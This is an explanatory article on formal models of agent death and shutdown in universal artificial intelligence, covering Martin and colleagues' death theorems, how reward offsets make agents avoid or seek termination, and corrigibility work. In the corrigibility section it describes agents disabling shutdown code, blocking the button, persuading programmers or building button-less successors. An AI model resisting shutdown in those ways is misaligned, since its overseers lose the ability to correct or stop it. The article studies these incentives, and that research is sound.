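# Formal definitions of death and shutdown for general intelligent agents, and what they imply for off-switches

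## Agents, environments and the ways a run can end

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it has observed so far, usually to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of an agent's death, and of what its operators do when they switch it off or interrupt it. The choice of definition matters because an agent that ranks its options by expected reward also ranks the options that lead to its own end, and their rank depends on how its designers modelled that end.

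Much of this work uses reinforcement learning in its most general form, where the environment can be anything a computer program could describe. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) traces the theory to Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter. Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s how to predict a sequence of bits from an unknown source. In the late 1990s, Hutter extended this method to agents whose actions change what they later observe.

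### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step $t$, the agent emits an action $a_t$, then the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. In the mathematics, the agent is its policy, with no hardware or power supply.

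The environment is also a function. It takes the history and the agent's latest action and returns a probability for each percept that might come next. These probabilities may depend on everything that has already happened, but not on actions the agent has yet to take.

In Legg's example, the environment tosses two fair coins in each cycle while the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1, and a wrong guess earns 0. After a guess of 1, the percept "one head, reward 1" has probability 1/2. After a guess of 0 or 2, the percept with reward 1 has probability 1/4. The remaining probability goes to percepts with reward 0. Always guessing 1 is the best policy if the coins are fair. If they might be biased, a policy that counts the heads so far can do better, but it needs the history as input to do so.

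### Discounted value

"As much reward as possible" is still too vague, because which agent collects more can depend on when one stops counting. Legg compares two agents. The first collects a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. The second spends 90 cycles looking for something better, averaging 0.1 per cycle, and then collects 1 in every cycle. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the second leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000.

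Discounting removes the ambiguity. The designer assigns a fixed weight $\gamma_k$ to the reward at each step $k$, choosing weights with a finite sum. With geometric weights $\alpha, \alpha^2, \alpha^3, \ldots$, the slow starter in Legg's comparison scores higher if $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.991, and otherwise the quick starter does.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ that ends just before step $t$, is then the expected sum of weighted future rewards:

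$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_{k\ge t} w_k \sum_{s} \nu(s\mid h,\pi)\, r(s),\qquad w_k=\frac{\gamma_k}{\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\cdots}$$

The formula sums over every future step $k$ and every string $s$ of percepts that could arrive from step $t$ to step $k$. Each term is the last reward in the string, $r(s)$, multiplied by the weight $w_k$ and by the probability of the string when the agent follows $\pi$. The weights $w_k$ are the designer's weights rescaled to add up to 1, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has value 1. The sum has no term for the case in which no percept arrives.

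### Where probability goes missing

In the coin game, the probabilities of the next percept add up to 1 after every guess. A learner that has to cope with every computable environment must drop this requirement, because some programs stop producing percepts.

Solomonoff treated every program as a hypothesis. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with $x$ when it runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which favours sequences with short programs. Legg points out that a single line of C prints an endless run of 1s, while a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the run of 1s gets a far higher prior.

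Some of these programs stop producing output. One prints 0110 and halts, and another prints 0110 and then loops forever. Both add to the probability that the sequence begins with 0110, but neither adds to the probability that it begins with 01100 or 01101. The combined probability of the two longer strings is therefore less than the probability of 0110.

The offending programs cannot be thrown out in advance because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures. The underlying reason is the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A computer can still produce a rising estimate by running more and more programs for more and more steps and adding up the weights of those whose output already begins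 with $x$. The estimate climbs towards the true probability and never exceeds it, but no one knows at any stage how far it still has to climb, since a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may be stuck or may be about to print its next symbol. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

An assignment of probabilities with such gaps is a semimeasure. Over the symbols 0 and 1, a semimeasure $\nu$ gives the empty string probability at most 1 and satisfies $\nu(x)\ge\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)$ for every string $x$. If both conditions hold with equality throughout, $\nu$ is an ordinary probability measure.

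Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a semimeasure in which the empty string has probability 1 and every string of length $n\ge 1$ has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$. The strings 0 and 1 then have probability 1/4 each, so half of the empty string's probability is lost at the first symbol. No more is lost after that. For example, 00 and 01 have probability 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 assigned to 0. Read literally, this semimeasure describes a source that with probability 1/2 never produces a symbol, and otherwise produces fair coin tosses forever.

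A source can also leak at every step. Let each new symbol, 0 or 1, have probability 0.4 given what came before. The loss is then 0.2 per step, and the chance that the sequence reaches ten symbols is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the loss in this per-step way, for an agent with history $h$ that takes action $a_t$:

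$$L_\nu(h,a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h,a_t)$$

Wyeth and Hutter measure the loss without conditioning on the string so far. For the leaking source, their losses, summed over all strings of a given length, are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. The per-step loss, which is conditioned on the string so far, is more natural for an agent choosing an action, because it can differ between actions, for example 0 for one and 1 for another. Martin and colleagues interpret this per-step loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step.

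Solomonoff normalisation repairs a semimeasure by dividing the probability of each next symbol by the sum over all next symbols, which turns the leaking source's 0.4 and 0.4 into 1/2 and 1/2. Legg notes that normalising the universal prior destroys its lower semicomputability, so most theoretical work keeps the unnormalised version. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines another construction, the measure mixture, which removes the contribution of every program that fails to produce an infinite string. Its definition takes a limit over ever longer continuations, so it specifies the result without giving a procedure for finding the programs to remove.

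### AI-mu, AI-xi and AIXI

Three idealised agents recur in this literature. All choose the policy with the highest value, and they differ only in the environment they use to calculate that value.

AI-mu uses the true environment, usually written $\mu$, so it has nothing to learn. It weighs all possible futures by their actual probabilities and takes the best action. This makes it convenient for proving theorems about how an agent acts when it has no mistaken beliefs.

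AI-xi uses a mixture $\xi$ over a countable class of candidate environments because it is not given $\mu$. Each candidate $\nu$ starts with a positive weight, and as percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted them well. Legg gives an example with three equally weighted hypotheses about a coin (two heads, two tails, or fair). After four heads in a row, the two-headed coin has weight 16/17, the fair coin 1/17 and the two-tailed coin zero, so the mixture gives the next toss a 33/34 chance of heads.

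AIXI is the special case in which the class contains every lower semicomputable environment and the starting weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. Legg notes that one environment whose percept probabilities sum to less than one is enough to make the whole mixture a semimeasure. AIXI's own forecast probabilities can therefore sum to less than one even when the true environment always returns a percept.

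Nobody can build AIXI. The weights are uncomputable, because a very short program for $\nu$ may exist but take too long to identify, and the theory assumes unlimited computing resources. Legg wrote in 2008 that attempts to scale the idea down had produced no algorithm that the mainstream of the field adopted, and that the theory had mainly been a mathematical tool for studying the properties of machine superintelligence.

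AIXI serves that purpose because it rules out some explanations for failure. If a computable agent walks off a cliff, the cause may be a bad training set or too little search. AIXI has no such limits, so its behaviour follows from the aim of maximising reward and its particular way of representing ignorance. A theorem by Hutter gives some support for treating AIXI as an ideal. It shows that if any agent can learn to perform optimally throughout a class of environments, the agent with a mixture over that class also does so in the long run. Martin and colleagues warn that future computable agents may behave in ways that an analysis of incomputable ones leaves out.

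The theorem has an exception that is relevant to death. In Hutter's "Heaven and Hell" environment, which Legg retells, the agent must choose between two unmarked doors. It receives plentiful reward forever behind one and none behind the other, and it can never come back. AI-mu picks the right door. AIXI, like any other agent without inside information, can only guess, because it learns which door is right only after it can no longer change its choice.

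### Absorbing states and what follows them

Most practical work uses a simpler model, the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The observation then describes the situation completely and is called a state. Legg's example is a pebble on a ring of 20 cells. The agent chooses a direction, a die roll determines how far the pebble moves, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the pebble lands on cell 5 or 15. If we add a pit at cell 10, a pebble that lands there stays there whatever the agent does. Cell 10 is then an absorbing state, which means it leads to itself with probability 1. If the pebble is in cell 9 and the agent chooses to move clockwise, there is a 1/6 chance that the pebble lands in the pit and never moves again.

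Textbooks use the same device to model the end of an episode, such as one play of a game, as entry into an absorbing state where every reward is zero. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 followed by the end become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The sum is unchanged, so one formula can cover both finite and endless tasks. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in a widely used open-source library of training environments. Once an episode reaches a terminal state, the learning algorithm sets the value of everything afterwards to 0.

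The library distinguishes this termination from truncation, where a run stops only because it reaches the experimenters' time limit. After a truncation, the algorithm still counts its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Towers and colleagues explain the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would put it into the wall a second later, because the calculation includes nothing after the finish. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued, so it will be slower and safer towards the end. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), treating such time limits as terminations is a common mistake that makes the agent optimise for a shorter future than its designers intended.

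### How one robot can stop

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards and earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. Its run can end in several ways that people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

| Event | What happens to the robot | What the model contains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | In a training simulation it falls down the stairs, and the simulator puts it back at the pharmacy | Zero value after the fall, then a fresh episode |
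| Truncation | The simulation reaches its limit of 1,000 steps | The estimated value of carrying on |
| Interruption | A nurse takes over the controls to let a bed pass, then hands them back | Further percepts, with the nurse's actions in place of the robot's for a while |
| Pause | A technician freezes the software overnight | The next percept, as if no time had passed |
| Shutdown | An operator presses the off button | Depends on the model |
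| Death | A fire destroys the robot and every copy of its software | No percept and no action, ever |

In the value calculation, the simulated fall is identical to death, even though the learning program runs thousands more episodes. An interruption, by contrast, never stops the cycle, and the robot can learn from what happens while the nurse is steering. The question of safe interruptibility is whether it will learn to avoid nurses.

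Pause and death are hard to tell apart. Time steps count cycles, not seconds, so a night without power leaves no gap in the history, and the robot could detect it only from an observation such as a clock reading. An outside observer can't conclude from a missing percept alone that the robot is dead, because the technician may still come back and restart it. The interruption is death only if no further percept ever arrives.

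Shutdown is the least settled entry. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) model it as something the agent does after observing that someone has pressed the button. The agent takes a final action from a set that counts as shutting down. For the hospital robot, that might mean parking by the wall and locking the medicine drawer. They admit that defining safe shutdown behaviour adequately is a difficult problem in its own right. Cutting the power requires no such action from the robot and may leave it blocking a fire door. The shutdown is a pause rather than an end if the operator switches the robot on again in the morning.

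### What operators want from an agent besides stopping

A robot that stops at the press of a button is of little use to its operators if it has already hidden the button. Soares and colleagues therefore ask for a broader disposition, which they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
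2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds has to be corrigible as well.

Soares and colleagues note that shutdown is trivial for a simple machine. It becomes difficult when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the way to the button, persuading the programmers not to press it, or building a successor that has no button. They study shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a small model of correction in general, and do not expect anyone to use their design in a real agent.

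Some later authors require less. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, stays close to the first requirement and sets the other three aside. He cites Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could satisfy that and still leave a broken button unrepaired. Thorstad loosens the formulation further by letting any request to shut down take the place of the button and requiring the agent to comply only in specified circumstances. He also allows the agent to try to bring about a request, because he sees nothing undesirable in an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

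## Two definitions of death and why they agree

Martin and colleagues give two formal definitions of death, both meant to match the ordinary idea that a dead agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. One uses the missing probability of a semimeasure, and the other uses an absorbing state. They prove that a value-maximising agent behaves identically under both definitions, provided the reward in the absorbing state is zero.

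### When no percept arrives

Semimeasure-death is the definition based on missing probability. An agent dies at step $t$ in an environment $\mu$ if it takes an action $a_t$ and $\mu$ returns no percept $e_t$. The probability of this is the semimeasure loss $L_\mu(h,a_t)$.

Under this definition, even an undamaged agent can stop, because its policy is a function that, after the first step, accepts only histories ending in a percept. Suppose the hospital robot has the history $a_1e_1a_2e_2$ and chooses $a_3$. If $e_3$ arrives, the policy takes the extended history and returns $a_4$. If $e_3$ never arrives, the history ends in an action, and the policy has no output for it. Reapplying the policy to $a_1e_1a_2e_2$ only returns $a_3$ again. Without $a_4$ there can be no $e_4$, so a single missing percept ends the run.

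### A state that repeats one percept

The alternative is an absorbing state like the pit on the pebble's ring. General environments have histories instead of states, so Martin and colleagues define the death state indirectly, using a death percept $e^d$ that consists of an observation $o^d$ and a reward $r^d$. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, the agent is in a death state at step $t$ if

$$\mu(e^d\mid h,a_t,\underbrace{e^d,a_{t+1},\ldots,e^d}_{\text{only death percepts}},a_{t'})=1$$

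for every step $t'\ge t$ and every choice of the actions after $a_t$. The environment is certain to return $e^d$ now, and however often it has done so, it is certain to return $e^d$ again whatever the agent does. The agent dies at the step where it enters this state.

Here the policy still receives longer and longer histories and returns actions, but the actions have no effect. The observation $o^d$ makes no difference, since the agent can do nothing with it.

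The reward $r^d$ does matter, because it recurs at every later step and the definition doesn't fix its size. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that many algorithms for learning by imitating an expert give absorbing states a reward of zero, often implicitly. They propose learning that reward from the expert's demonstrations instead. By their formula, a reward of $r$ in the absorbing state adds $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of only 0.1 adds 9.9.

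The definitions also appear to conflict. An environment with a death state may lose probability too, so the agent seems able to die in two different ways.

### Building the equivalent environment

Martin and colleagues resolve the conflict by converting any environment $\mu$ into a companion $\mu'$ in which all death is entry into a death state:

1. Add a death percept $e^d$ to the set of percepts. It has to be new, so that no ordinary percept can be mistaken for it.
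2. Set its reward to 0.
3. While the agent is alive, keep the probability of every ordinary percept as it was in $\mu$.
4. Give $e^d$ the missing probability, so that $\mu'(e^d\mid h,a_t)=L_\mu(h,a_t)$.
5. Make it permanent. Once $e^d$ has appeared, it has probability 1 at every later step, and all other percepts have probability 0.

The result is a proper probability measure. While the agent is alive, the probabilities of the next percept add up to

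$$\sum_{e_t}\mu(e_t\mid h,a_t)+L_\mu(h,a_t)=1,$$

because the loss is by definition whatever the sum lacks. After death they add up to 1 because $e^d$ has all the probability. Semimeasure-death therefore cannot happen in $\mu'$, and the chance of entering the death state at any step equals the chance of semimeasure-death at that step in $\mu$.

Solomonoff normalisation, by contrast, rescales the probabilities of the ordinary continuations until they sum to 1. For the leaking source, the construction here instead keeps both probabilities at 0.4 and adds a third possibility with probability 0.2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this construction to sequences in general and calls it the canonical completion. An extra symbol takes the missing probability, and no ordinary symbol follows it. That version has no counterpart to step 2, since a bare sequence includes no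 rewards. The missing probability determines everything about $\mu'$ except the reward for being dead, which Martin and colleagues have to choose.

### The proof

Their Theorem 5 states that every policy $\pi$ has the same value in both environments after any history $h$ in which the agent is still alive:

$$V^\pi_\mu(h)=V^\pi_{\mu'}(h).$$

$\pi$ must also specify actions for histories that contain $e^d$. These histories never occur in $\mu$, so any actions will do.

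The proof starts from the value formula for $\mu'$, in which each string $s$ of future percepts contributes only its last reward. It then sorts the strings by their last percept.

If a string ends in $e^d$, its last reward is 0, so it contributes nothing however probable it is. If it ends in an ordinary percept, there are two possibilities. Either $e^d$ occurs somewhere earlier in the string, and then the string has probability 0, because nothing ordinary can follow $e^d$. Or the string contains only ordinary percepts, and then step 3 of the construction guarantees that it has the same probability in $\mu'$ as in $\mu$. This leaves

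$$V^\pi_{\mu'}(h)=\sum_{k\ge t}w_k\Big(\sum_{s\text{ without }e^d}\mu(s\mid h,\pi)\,r(s)+\sum_{s\text{ ending in }e^d}\mu'(s\mid h,\pi)\cdot 0\Big)=V^\pi_\mu(h).$$

The argument requires no assumptions about $\pi$, so it holds for every policy. The two environments rank all policies in the same order and have the same best policies.

### Three steps with a 20 percent risk

Suppose the designer gives the first three steps a weight of 1/3 each and later steps no weight. Every percept carries a reward of 1, and each step has a 20 percent chance that no percept arrives.

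In $\mu$, a percept arrives at step 1 with probability 0.8, at step 2 with probability $0.8^2=0.64$ and at step 3 with probability $0.8^3=0.512$. The value is $(0.8+0.64+0.512)/3=1.952/3$, or about 0.651.

In $\mu'$, every run has three percepts, and we can list the runs in full:

| Percepts received | Probability | Total reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| death, death, death | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
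| ordinary, death, death | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| ordinary, ordinary, death | 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 2 | 0.256 |
| ordinary, ordinary, ordinary | 0.512 | 3 | 1.536 |

The probabilities add up to 1. The last column adds up to 1.952, which gives the same value of 0.651.

The match between the values in $\mu$ and $\mu'$ depends on the death reward being zero. In $\mu'$ the agent spends an expected 1.048 of the three steps dead, so a death reward of 0.5 would raise the total by 0.524 and the value to about 0.825, while the value in $\mu$ would not change.

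The match also depends on how we define value. *On the Computability of AIXI* points out that Hutter's original definition for an infinite future counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. If we likewise counted only the runs that survive all three steps, the value in $\mu$ would fall to $1.536/3=0.512$, but the value in $\mu'$ would still be 0.651, because every run there reaches step 3. In the paper's more extreme example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ and then nothing, forever. The original definition assigns the first action a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. Martin and colleagues instead count every reward the agent receives before the end, and Theorem 5 requires this definition.

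### What the equivalence implies

$\mu$ has no death percept and no death reward, yet the agent ranks its options as if it received reward 0 at every step after death. This is because the value formula has no term for a percept that doesn't arrive, and omitting a term from a sum is the same as adding zero. Wyeth and Hutter, who doubt that missing probability has to mean death, describe the same result as the run ending and the agent keeping the discounted rewards it has collected so far.

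This zero is a point on the reward scale, so a designer who adds a constant to all the other rewards changes how death compares with them. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) argues that treating a zero after termination as "no information" introduces a hidden bias when rewards are always positive or always negative.

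An agent can also weigh the risk of death without any explicit concept of it. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the environment ends with no reward. If rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3. Both actions have an expected reward of 1 at the next step, so the difference comes entirely from later rewards, which the agent loses if the environment ends. A value-maximising agent therefore avoids action 2, although its model contains only percepts, probabilities and rewards. Martin and colleagues note that such an agent doesn't need a representation of death that its designers could recognise. An engineer who searched the model for a variable representing death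 might find none and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the risk.

Semimeasures can also represent any sequence of death probabilities. Multiplying a proper measure's probabilities for all percepts at step $t$ by $1-d_t$ gives the agent a chance $d_t$ of dying at that step. The risk could be zero for 1,000 steps and 10 percent at each step after that, or it could depend on the agent's actions. Infinitely many semimeasures have the same sequence of death probabilities, because this method works with any proper measure. AIXI's class, however, includes only the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below.

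Martin and colleagues chose the death reward that makes the two definitions agree. This weakens their argument that agreement between such different definitions suggests the definitions capture something general about death, rather than a quirk of one model.

### Four test cases

The following cases show how far the definitions agree when neither is adjusted to fit the other. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the last column gives the value from that point on.

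| Case | Semimeasure-death? | Death state? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently frozen screen, reward 0 | No | Yes | 0, the same as death |
| Long pause | No | No | The same as without the pause |
| Sealed box, reward 1 forever | No | Yes | 1, the maximum |
| Agent still acts, reward 0 forever | No | No | 0, the same as death |

If a robot's camera is certain to stay stuck on one image and its reward is certain to stay at 0 whatever it does, the robot is in a death state, with exactly the value of death. This isn't semimeasure-death, because percepts keep arriving. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance at each step that the picture will move again, the robot is not in a death state. It could not tell for certain which situation it is in from any finite run of identical images.

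If a technician stops the software for a year and then restarts it, the next percept arrives at the next step, so neither definition applies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) acknowledges that dividing a robot's life into discrete steps may seem unnatural, but points out that its electronics run at discrete frequencies. The designers could instead model the pause as a blank percept with reward 0 for every second. The pause still wouldn't be a death state, because it ends, but its value could be close to that of death. If each step counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, a pause of 10,000 steps reduces the value of what follows to less than 0.005 percent of what it would otherwise be. In the original model, which has no blank percepts for the pause, a pause that never ends is semimeasure-death even if the processor is still running, as in the program that prints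 0110 and then loops forever.

An agent in a sealed box sees the same blank wall and receives a reward of 1 at every step, regardless of its actions. This is a death state because the definition doesn't fix the death reward. It isn't semimeasure-death, and Theorem 5 doesn't apply because the theorem requires a death reward of zero. AI-mu would enter the box at the first opportunity, since no other future can be worth more. Without the zero-reward requirement, the death-state definition covers any permanent loss of influence, including one that a reward maximiser would choose.

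The robot goes on delivering medicine, but a broken connection permanently fixes its reward at 0. It sees different corridors depending on where it drives, so it is not in a death state, and it is not dead under the other definition either. But every policy now has value 0, so AI-mu would be indifferent between breaking this connection, which leaves the hospital with a working robot, and destroying itself.

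## How the zero of reward makes an agent avoid or seek its end

The value formula assigns a dead agent's future a value of zero. An agent that maximises value therefore avoids death when its other options are worth more than zero, and seeks death when they are worth less. Whether it avoids or seeks death depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale, even though that choice usually makes no difference.

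### Certain death with positive and negative rewards

Martin and colleagues prove this for AI-mu, which knows its true environment, when an action $a'$ is certain to kill the agent at once. They first prove a lemma that $a'$ has value 0 whatever the agent planned to do next. Since $L_\mu(h,a')=1$, every percept has probability 0 after $a'$, so all the terms in the value formula are zero. They also assume that at least one action always has a nonzero value. This excludes cases like the robot with the broken reward connection, where the agent has no reason to choose one action over another.

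Theorem 7 shows that if rewards are bounded and never negative, AI-mu never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. Such an action has value 0. The theorem assumes that some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because it is a weighted sum of non-negative rewards. AI-mu always picks an action with the highest value, so it never picks the fatal one.

Under Theorem 8, if rewards are bounded and always negative, AI-mu takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately whenever one is available. Such an action has value 0. Every other action has a value below 0, because it leaves some chance that AI-mu receives another percept, and the reward for that percept and all later rewards are negative.

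The proof of this second result needs rewards strictly below 0, though Martin and colleagues sometimes describe the result as covering rewards from −1 to 0. If a robot could sit in a cupboard and receive exactly 0 forever, doing so would have the same value as death, and AI-mu might choose either.

Suppose the hospital robot receives 1 at each step in which it completes a delivery and 0 at every other step. By Theorem 7, it won't throw itself down a lift shaft if it could still make a delivery. If its designers then subtract 2 from every reward, a delivery earns −1 and any other step earns −2. A delivery still earns 1 more than any other step, but the robot will now jump if it is standing beside the open shaft and the fall is certain to destroy it before the next percept.

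Neither theorem covers an action with a 99 percent risk of death, or a death ten steps away. For those cases we need to know how shifting the rewards changes the value of a policy under which the agent might survive for a while.

### Why adding a constant matters here

In a standard reinforcement learning problem, a percept arrives at every step and the weights add up to 1. Adding a constant $c$ to all rewards therefore raises the value of every policy by $c$, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number $a$ multiplies every value by $a$. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, which is why Martin and colleagues call their result surprising.

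If the agent can die, it receives the constant only at the steps it lives to see. Let $T^\pi$ be the weighted share of the future that the agent can expect to live through under policy $\pi$:

$$T^\pi=\sum_{k\ge t} w_k\,\Pr(\text{a percept arrives at step }k\mid\pi).$$

$T^\pi$ is 1 if the agent is certain to survive forever and 0 if it is certain to die at once. When the designer replaces each reward $r$ with $ar+c$, the value of the policy becomes

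$$aV^\pi+c\,T^\pi.$$

The factor $a$ is the same for all policies, so rescaling never changes their order. The constant $c$ has a larger effect on the value of policies that keep the agent alive longer. If $c$ is large in magnitude, the second term dominates, and the agent mostly tries to prolong its life when $c$ is positive and to shorten it when $c$ is negative. Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as, in a certain sense, a parameter for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

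### Shifting the rewards in the perilous environment

The perilous environment of Wyeth and Hutter shows what happens between the extremes. There, always choosing the safe action 1, which pays 1, has value 1. Always choosing action 2, which pays 2 or ends the run with equal probability, has value 2/3. The weight at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, and the agent receives its reward at that step only if it has survived $t$ coin tosses, which also has probability $2^{-t}$:

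$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=2\sum_{t\ge1}4^{-t}=\tfrac23.$$

These values hold if a missing percept means death. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation instead, and it gives action 2 a higher value.

The weighted share of the future that the agent lives through is 1 with action 1 and 1/3 with action 2. After adding $c$ to both rewards, the values are

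$$V_1=1+c,\qquad V_2=\tfrac23+\tfrac{c}{3}.$$

The two policies have equal value at $c=-1/2$, and below that the deadly action is better. Comparing these two policies is enough because an agent that survives a step faces the same choice again, with the same relative weights.

| Constant $c$ | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Always action 2, if death also pays $c$ |
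|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

With $c=-0.75$, both rewards are positive, but the agent still accepts a 50 percent risk of death at every step. Multiplying these rewards by 0.8 gives 0.2 and 1, within the usual range from 0 to 1. The values become 0.2 and 0.33, so the agent still prefers action 2. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, since action 2 is not certain to kill, but it shows that positive rewards alone don't make an agent cautious. Death is the worst outcome on this scale, but a safe life is worth only 0.2 more, so the chance of a higher reward outweighs the risk of death.

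The last column shows how to restore the original order. The designer models death as a state with its own percept and adds $c$ to the reward for death as well as to the others. Always choosing action 2 leaves the agent dead for 2/3 of the weighted future, which adds $2c/3$ and brings the value to $2/3+c$. Action 1 is then better by 1/3 whatever $c$ is. Because a percept now arrives at every step, adding a constant to every reward again leaves the order unchanged. The designer still has to decide how bad death is compared with everything else, but can now do so explicitly by choosing the reward for death.

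### The same effect in trained systems

Researchers who train robots have run into this effect repeatedly, because their algorithms usually assign zero to everything after the end of an episode. In Q-learning, for example, the algorithm estimates the discounted sum of rewards that follows each action in each state. *ReBound* (2026), which deals with training for agile driving, gives the standard target for this estimate when a collision ends the episode:

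$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,(1-z_t)\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a').$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the car collides at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so a collision removes the second term. Suppose a car on an endless track receives a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$. Crashing then lowers its return by 99. If its designers instead give it a reward of $-1$ per step, perhaps to make it hurry, crashing raises its return by 99.

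Kostrikov and colleagues found the effect in 2018 in imitation learning algorithms. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1, two common choices of reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

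To see how much the sign of the reward contributes by itself, they used an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. The agent reached episode rewards of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task may therefore be weak evidence that the agent learned from the expert.

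The same positive reward is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert moves from start to middle to goal. A detour returns from the middle to the start once before finishing. By their figures, the move from start to middle earns about 0.301, the move from middle to goal earns 0.477 and the move back earns roughly nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route has a discounted return of 0.77 and the detour has 1.06, so the agent has a reason to return to the start instead of finishing.

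A similar failure occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward and no special treatment of the end, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. It learned the tasks quickly once the algorithm also learned a reward for the state after the end.

Rewards that can take either sign don't solve the problem. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses such rewards, tends to give negative ones early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

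*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls an agent's tendency to avoid its end survival bias and its tendency to seek it termination bias. It also points out a weakness in the remedy of learning a reward for the end. If a task can end in several ways and most of the expected reward comes from having ended, the agent may not distinguish success from failure. For example, a robot that drops the block off the table might get as much reward as one that stacks it. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that this remedy turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires programmers to add extra terminal states to the environment.

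More recent work has found the effect in safety measures. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a training method in which breaking a safety constraint raises the probability of termination, $\delta$, and the algorithm multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$. This shrinks penalties too. Suppose a robot gets 1 for its task but loses 3 for drawing too much power, so its reward is −2. If it also breaks a constraint and $\delta$ rises to 0.5, its reward becomes −1. At $\delta=1$ it is 0, so the worst violation gives the best score. The method avoids this by making every reward term non-negative, so that the robot gets a bonus for saving power instead of a penalty for wasting it.

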